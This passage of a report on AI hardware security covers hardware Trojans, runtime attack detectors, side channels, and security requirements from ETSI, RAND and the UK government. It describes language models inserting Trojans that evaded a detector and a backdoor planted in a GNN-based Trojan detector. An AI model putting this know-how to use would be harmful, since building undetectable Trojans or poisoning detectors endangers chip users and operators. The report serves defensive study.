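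Better software only helps, however, if the images show the difference. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same images with a more precise method, which compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. The method found all the changes on all four chips, including those the earlier study had missed. But the researchers also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look practically identical, including five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip. In simulation, swapping just two cells in a processor design created a Trojan that could give every program full privileges. The researchers didn't manufacture the chip.

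A neural network trained on these pictures would probably also miss such a swap. Sharper or more specialised microscopy might reveal the difference, at a high cost. The researchers recommend a simpler remedy: avoiding the lookalike cells in chips that need strong protection. It is unclear how far any of this applies to current AI chips, which have much smaller features than the 28 nanometres at which the problem first appeared.

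### Detecting attacks on a running machine

Processors have performance counters, which record events such as cache misses and memory accesses. Attacks can change these counts. For example, Rowhammer causes many memory accesses and Prime+Probe causes many cache misses. To build a detector, engineers record the counters in short time windows during normal work and during known attacks, then train a classifier to tell the two apart. Tehranipoor and Farahmandi, in *AI for Microelectronics Security*, list runtime monitoring among the promising uses of AI, but don't measure how well it works.

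The main difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose one window in a million contains an attack, and the detector catches every attack but also raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal windows. In a million windows, there would be one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%, although the detector is right 99.9% of the time. If each window lasts 10 milliseconds, a million windows take less than three hours, and the operator gets a false alarm every 10 seconds. To have only one false alarm for each true one, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

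An operator can improve these odds by waiting for several alarms in a row. There is time to do this because even the fastest GPUThor takeover took more than a minute, or over 6,000 windows of this length. False alarms tend to cluster, since a harmless program with unusual memory use may look suspicious for as long as it runs, so three in a row would happen more often than the roughly once in a billion windows expected if they were independent. It therefore also helps to respond mildly at first, such as by slowing the program down or refreshing its memory more often, and to stop it only if there is other evidence, such as a rise in corrected memory errors.

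Per-row activation counting is probably a better defense against Rowhammer than machine learning, because it relies on a fixed limit that an attacker can't evade by making the program look normal. Total memory traffic is a much poorer signal, especially on an AI server, where a language model reads billions of weights for each token.

Cache attacks have no such clear limit, so a classifier is more useful against them. It can't detect an attacker who only reads the GPU's power sensor or holds a probe near the chip, because neither method affects the victim's cache. NVIDIA GPUs turn off their performance counters in confidential mode, so a detector that relies on them wouldn't work there.

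### Attackers can use AI too

Machine learning has made side-channel attacks more powerful. Correlation analysis needs an assumption about how the chip leaks, but a neural network can learn the pattern from examples recorded on an identical device, and can combine many weak signals. Researchers have used this approach to recognise words from a Raspberry Pi's electromagnetic signal and to identify models from a GPU's power use. Designers can attack their own prototypes in the same way and repair the leaks they find. A failed attack doesn't prove that the chip is safe, though, since a better network or more recordings might succeed.

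Language models can write Trojans as well as look for them. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four models to add Trojans to four designs and tested the results against an improved version of the detector GNN4TJ, which they had trained on 884 clean designs and 3,536 with Trojans. The original had been trained on only 23 designs. Across 64 combinations of model, design and type of Trojan, the models evaded the improved detector in 23, or 36%.

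This figure overstates the detector's performance. In about 40% of the cases, the code was faulty or failed its functional tests, so there was no working Trojan to detect. The detector missed about 60% of the working Trojans. Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful of the four models, produced 12 working Trojans, and the detector missed 11 of them. The researchers used GPT-4 because the newer GPT-5 would refuse requests for Trojans. Refusals can deter casual attackers, but one of the other models was Meta's Llama 3.3, which anyone can download and run privately.

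Attackers may also target the detector's training. *PoisonedGNN* (2023) describes how to plant a backdoor in a graph neural network used for hardware security, with GNN4TJ as the example. A company that buys a detector therefore has to trust the detector's supplier as well as the chip's.

Finding bugs in existing hardware helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders need to act quickly. A fix for the EDK II code is available, but Anthropic expects it could take months to reach servers in use. ThreatRoundup reports that working attack code is already public, though there are no reports of real attacks. Processors are even harder to fix after manufacture. An attacker can run a tool like VSpector on a published design for the same $909, so designers should run it before they send the chip to the factory.

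### AI alongside formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for every possible input, a guarantee that no language model or fuzzer can provide. But someone has to state the property, and a Trojan can go undetected if it does something nobody thought to forbid. Popryho and colleagues note that formal methods can rule out Trojans only when the specification covers all allowed behaviour, which is feasible for few designs.

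Language models can help protect hardware by reading documents that describe what a chip should do and suggesting properties for a formal tool to prove. An engineer has to check these properties, since proving the wrong one achieves nothing. Formal tools can also help models repair bugs. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026), a model couldn't repair a bug in a RISC-V processor from the code alone. When the researchers also gave it one property that a formal tool had shown to be false, the model found the bug and corrected it.

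This combination makes language models' false alarms much less of a problem, because a simulator or formal tool can reject many wrong answers before a person sees them. Processor designers already have enough evidence to justify adding a tool like VSpector to their existing tests. It is less certain how well it would work on AI accelerators, because the studies used open-source circuits and processors, with public specifications that a model may have seen in training. NVIDIA and Google could run the same tests on their own chips, but their customers can't, because the designs are secret.

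## What should AI hardware be required to do?

ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) makes secure boot and separation between customers mandatory, but it sets no requirements for error correction, Rowhammer or side channels. RAND has described much stricter protection for model weights, though in 2024 it considered the strictest level unachievable. The right requirements depend on who can reach the hardware and what the model is worth, so neither approach suits every machine.

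### From a survey to a specification

ETSI gave hardware requirements less than a page in its 2022 survey. Its main point was that hashes and digital signatures normally protect data against tampering, but compromised hardware can defeat both and also leak selected data. This is true, but it is too general for a chip designer to implement or a tester to measure. More usefully, the survey refers designers to a public catalogue of known design mistakes maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. At the time, 95 of the catalogue's 918 entries concerned hardware.

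A later report, ETSI (2023), lists 16 threats to an AI computing platform and 21 to the models, data and training scripts on it. They include the threat that an attacker reads or changes a model's weights in memory, though the report doesn't explain how an attacker would do this. The report leaves out countermeasures against anyone who destroys the platform or takes complete control of it by physical means or by deceiving staff. The 2026 specification adopts this list of threats unchanged, which may explain why it contains so little about physical attacks.

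### What the 2026 specification demands

The specification is for designers of platforms in data centres and edge computing, where servers are close to the people or machines that use them. Makers of phones and embedded devices may adapt it. The word "shall" marks an obligation, and "should" marks a recommendation.

A compliant platform must use secure boot, forbid remote access to accounts with full administrator rights, and disable debugging ports after manufacture. It must keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit, and process them in isolated environments. Customers who share an accelerator must not be able to use each other's portion or exceed their own. The platform must also log events that affect models and data. If it trains models, it must be able to resume training after a fault or an attack.

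Several protections against a hostile operator are only recommendations. They include checking a model's integrity before using it, protecting the link between CPU and accelerator, separating customers through hardware rather than software, and tying a model's decryption to a particular accelerator.

An annex describes the hardware that could provide these functions. The CPU side and the accelerator each have a root of trust, protected start-up code, a unique secret key and a TEE. To set up a protected workload, the CPU's TEE checks its own side, requests measurements from the accelerator's TEE and verifies them. The two TEEs then agree on an encryption key only if the administrator's policy requires one. ETSI also accepts isolation without encryption on the link between the CPU and the accelerator, but isolation alone wouldn't stop someone with a probe on the wiring.

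A platform can comply without following this annex, because it is only informative. The drafters changed "shall" to "should" in the annex in March 2026, two months before publication. In the main text, roots of trust and attestation appear only in examples of how a designer might meet a requirement.

### How could anyone test compliance?

The specification contains no test procedures, but some of its requirements are easy to turn into tests. A tester could change one byte of the start-up code and confirm that the machine refuses to run it, or cause a fault during training and measure how much work is lost. To check the separation between customers and catch flaws like LeftoverLocals, the tester could fill the accelerator's memory with a known pattern from one account, release the memory, and then search for the pattern from another account.

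Other requirements are impossible to test as written. One is that it "shall not be possible" for one customer to gain access to another's content, but a tester can only report that they found no way to do it. The requirement should define an attacker and a minimum effort, such as running the best-known Rowhammer patterns on each memory bank for a day. Testing the 384 banks of an RTX A6000 one after another would then take over a year, so testers would have to choose a sample.

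The text also contradicts itself. Designers must both disable external physical interfaces and control access through them, which the 2023 report offered as alternatives. Rules on software updates and vulnerability reports come only from EN 303 645, a standard for consumer devices connected to the internet. ETSI says the standard's baseline requirements apply, but also lists it among documents "not required for conformance". An annex reproduces the standard's checklist, with blank columns for recording which provisions a product supports. A buyer who cares about updates should ask to see the completed checklist rather than rely on a general claim of compliance.

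### The baseline standard for AI systems

ETSI (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is the European baseline standard for the security of AI systems. Its 13 principles mainly concern the developers and operators of models, so the standard affects hardware through the duties of those who buy or rent it. They must keep an inventory of their assets and assess the risks of external components. Developers must supply security updates where possible and have a plan for risks that no update can fix. AMD's Milan processors pose such a risk because AMD can't correct the start-up code built into the chip. Anyone who retires a system must securely delete its data, which on a rented server should include whatever remains in GPU memory.

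Developers must also give confidential weights "proportionate protections", but the standard doesn't define the term, and operators may consider cost when choosing controls. Two companies could therefore protect equally valuable weights very differently and both claim to comply. Compliance with this standard should still be easier to assess than compliance with the platform specification, because ETSI has a separate document on how to assess it.

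### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers who look for easy targets. Level 3 covers organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 covers ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 covers top-priority operations by the most capable agencies. Each level includes the security measures of the levels below it.

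At level 5, a laboratory keeps its stored weights on a network with no outside connection. Guards protect the hardware, and nobody may work on it unsupervised. The laboratory disables most communication in the hardware itself, inspects devices routinely and uses formal verification for key components. It protects against side channels by adding noise or delays and making the model respond in constant time. It also makes its own hardware or buys from an extremely reliable supplier.

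These rules conflict with running a public service, because customers need to reach the model over the internet. RAND therefore recommended developing a new device based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant unit that uses secret keys without releasing them. The new device would use a model's weights without releasing them. SecurityWeek reported that such measures could take five years to put in place, until about 2029.

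The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. NVIDIA and the cloud providers now sell it, although TEE.fail has since shown that cheap equipment can defeat the CPU's part of the protection. The experts disagreed much more about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state agency. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates of what might work.

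### Which levels have laboratories reached?

There is little public evidence of which security levels AI laboratories have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that laboratories don't state their levels publicly. The speaker estimates that most frontier laboratories are finishing level 2 or reaching level 3, and that a few may have begun on level 4, but this is only one person's impression.

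*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that laboratories are not close to level 5. It is the first version of a proposed standard for that level, based on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware, and describes some of them as "significant departures" from current practice.

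### What the UK government asked for

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) is a call for information and sets no requirements. The government asked companies and researchers what could protect AI computing centres and at what cost. It also asked which protections operators could add to existing machines and which they would have to build in from the start.

The eight proposed research areas show where officials saw gaps. The officials wanted attestation that covers everything from the chip to the weights and software agents, with a practical way to introduce it in large clusters. They also wanted confidential computing that better resists side channels, controls that make weights harder to copy, and monitoring of the fast links between accelerators, through which an intruder could move weights to another machine.

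Responses were due by 28 February. The UK government planned to use them to refine its research priorities and design technical pilots, and said it might publish a short summary.

### The documents compared

The table compares the platform specification, the baseline standard, the measures RAND adds at level 5 and the British research areas. A dash means there is no specific provision, though for level 5 a lower level may already contain one.

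| Requirement | Platform specification (2026) | Baseline standard (2025) | Added at level 5 (2024) | British research areas (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Only in examples and annexes | – | Formal verification of key hardware | Trusted computing for AI |
| Secure boot | Mandatory | – | – | Included |
| Isolation | Mandatory between customers; hardware-based isolation recommended | Separate development environments mandatory | Stored weights on an isolated network | Controlled links between systems with different levels of trust |
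| Memory protection | Isolated processing mandatory; nothing on encrypting memory or correcting errors | "Proportionate" protection of confidential weights | Measures against side channels | Better confidential computing |
| Attestation | Only in examples and annexes | Hashes of shared model components mandatory | – | From the chip to the weights |
| Key storage | Hardware protection recommended for keys that authenticate model records | – | No alternative way to recover lost keys | – |
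| Resistance to physical attack | Debugging ports disabled | – | Guards, supervision and inspections | – |
| Logging | Mandatory; protection against changes recommended | Mandatory | – | Monitoring of whole systems |
| Updates | Only through the consumer-device standard | Mandatory where possible | – | – |
| Supply chain | Covers models and data, not chips | Risk assessment of external components mandatory | Own hardware or an extremely reliable supplier | – |

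### What the recent attacks reveal

A server with both error correction and the IOMMU switched off could meet the platform specification's explicit requirements, although these settings made the GPU attacks of 2025 and 2026 much easier. ETSI recommends a module that monitors hardware, including memory, for faults. If designers make the module count corrected errors, it could give early warning of an attack like GPUThor.

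The same module could also help an attacker. The annex recommends that it let applications read the hardware's state in real time. If that state includes power and temperature, one customer could use the readings to identify another customer's model, as researchers did on an NVIDIA A40. The specification should let customers read only data about their own work.

The annex recommends using the BMC to recover from an attack, since it works even when the rest of the server doesn't. This is practical, but a compromised BMC could sabotage the recovery, much as iLOBleed sabotaged updates. In 2023, ETSI advised operators to keep the management network separate from the network carrying users' data. The 2026 specification doesn't repeat this advice, even though following it would make many attacks on BMCs harder.

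The recommended integrity check takes place before the model runs. It would miss weights that an attacker later changes in memory, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, unless the operator repeats the check on the copy in memory. The specification also does not require proof that the CPU's and GPU's attestation reports come from the same machine, a gap that TEE.fail exploited.

### A camera with its own model

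The maker of a camera has to assume that the buyer may be the attacker. The camera needs secure boot, disabled debugging ports and model weights encrypted with a key that stays inside the chip. It should accept only signed updates and refuse older versions with known flaws. The maker should also state how many years it will supply updates, because cameras often stay in use for a long time.

Each camera should have its own key, so that a key stolen from one doesn't unlock the others. This doesn't protect the model, since every camera contains the same weights and a thief needs to extract them only once. At BarraCUDA's rate, a thousand machines could do the computation to extract a model with 100,000 weights in ten hours. Masking or shuffling may therefore be worth the extra work for a small, valuable model. Otherwise, the maker should keep the model on a server or accept that a determined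 competitor could copy it.

A camera that runs only its maker's software doesn't need protection against co-tenants. If people's safety depends on the camera, regularly checking whether the model's weights have been altered matters more than keeping them secret.

### A company that rents shared GPUs

A company that rents GPUs can't inspect the building or replace the firmware, so it has to put its requirements into the contract. ETSI likewise recommends that contracts with cloud providers support the baseline standard.

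Even with an open-weight model, the company needs answers to be correct and prompts to stay private. The contract should require the provider to use error correction, keep the IOMMU active and erase all GPU memory between customers. The provider should also hide power and temperature readings from other customers, isolate its BMCs and reinstall firmware before giving a server to a new customer. The company can't verify most of this itself, so it should ask for an independent audit.

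A guaranteed share of the GPU doesn't guarantee speed, because a limit on memory use wouldn't stop another customer on the same GPU from filling a shared queue, as Han and Talbot did. The company should therefore insist on a whole GPU or a hardware partition that doesn't share multiprocessors with other customers.

If the weights are private, the company also needs confidential mode and a key service that accepts only processors the provider has endorsed. Confidential mode requires some extra computing capacity, which a company with an open-weight model and harmless prompts can avoid paying for.

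### A laboratory with frontier weights

A laboratory that expects to attract state attackers should plan for level 5 now, because new buildings and hardware take years. It also has to find every copy of the weights because, as RAND points out, strong protection for one copy achieves little if a less secure one exists elsewhere.

One useful measure is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the machines may send out only text. A GPU that produces 11,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends out 44 KB per second. An attacker who disguised the weights as text would need about 260 days to send them out through one GPU, but only about six hours through a thousand. The limit therefore has to cover the whole site, and it can't be lower than customers' normal traffic.

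This may help explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm legitimate use. Limits are more clearly worthwhile for stored copies and training machines, which don't have to answer requests from the public and can have much slower outside connections.

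The laboratory should use confidential computing as one layer among several. It could sign endorsements for its own processors and, as Apple does for some components, require attestation from two suppliers' roots of trust. Some experts also wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, but others considered this limit unnecessary or unworkable. Hardware could reduce this conflict by letting researchers work with a model through an interface that never releases its weights.

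Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't protect the ideas behind the model, which a thief may be able to learn from just a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to training methods and design knowledge, and identifies 44 ways to steal them.

### Should the requirements be binding?

ETSI's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone won't secure AI systems, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A company loses money if someone steals its model, but other people may suffer the greater harm if the thief uses it for cyberattacks. The company has little financial reason to pay to prevent that harm.

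Buyers also lack the information to demand better hardware. NVIDIA doesn't publish which error-correcting code its GPUs use, and few customers know to ask about the IOMMU. A provider that turns on every protection offers slightly slower machines than its competitors, and customers can't see the benefit.

The usual objection is cost, which varies widely between measures. The IOMMU and error correction cost little, while level 5 requires new buildings and slows down research. A law that applied level 5 to everyone would drive small companies out of the market and protect many models that nobody wants to steal. Cost is therefore a good reason to match the requirements to the value and danger of the model, though it hardly justifies leaving cheap protections off.

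Lock-in is a harder problem. ETSI noted in 2022 that different makers' TEEs were mostly incompatible, whereas TPMs follow a common standard. A law requiring a particular TEE would favour the few companies that sell it. Tying a model's decryption to one accelerator also makes it harder for the customer to change suppliers. Lawmakers could instead require a result, such as preventing the operator from reading the weights, and accept any design that an independent tester confirms achieves it. A common format for attestation reports, which the internet standards body IETF has been developing, would make products easier to compare.

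Standards can also become outdated quickly. NVIDIA recommended error correction against Rowhammer in July 2025, and GPUThor defeated error correction 13 months later. The platform specification took 29 months to go from first draft to publication, and it doesn't address attacks disclosed during that time. Error correction still stops most bit flips, so a law requiring it as a minimum would still be useful, but a law that declared it sufficient would have failed.

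Lawmakers could therefore start with duties that are unlikely to become outdated. Chip makers should state which attacks their products aren't designed to resist, provide updates for a fixed period and let independent researchers test their protections. Cloud providers should let customers switch on the protections the hardware already has. The attacks to test should be listed in a separate document that experts can revise every year. Level 5 shouldn't be compulsory yet, because specialists still disagree about which of its measures would work.
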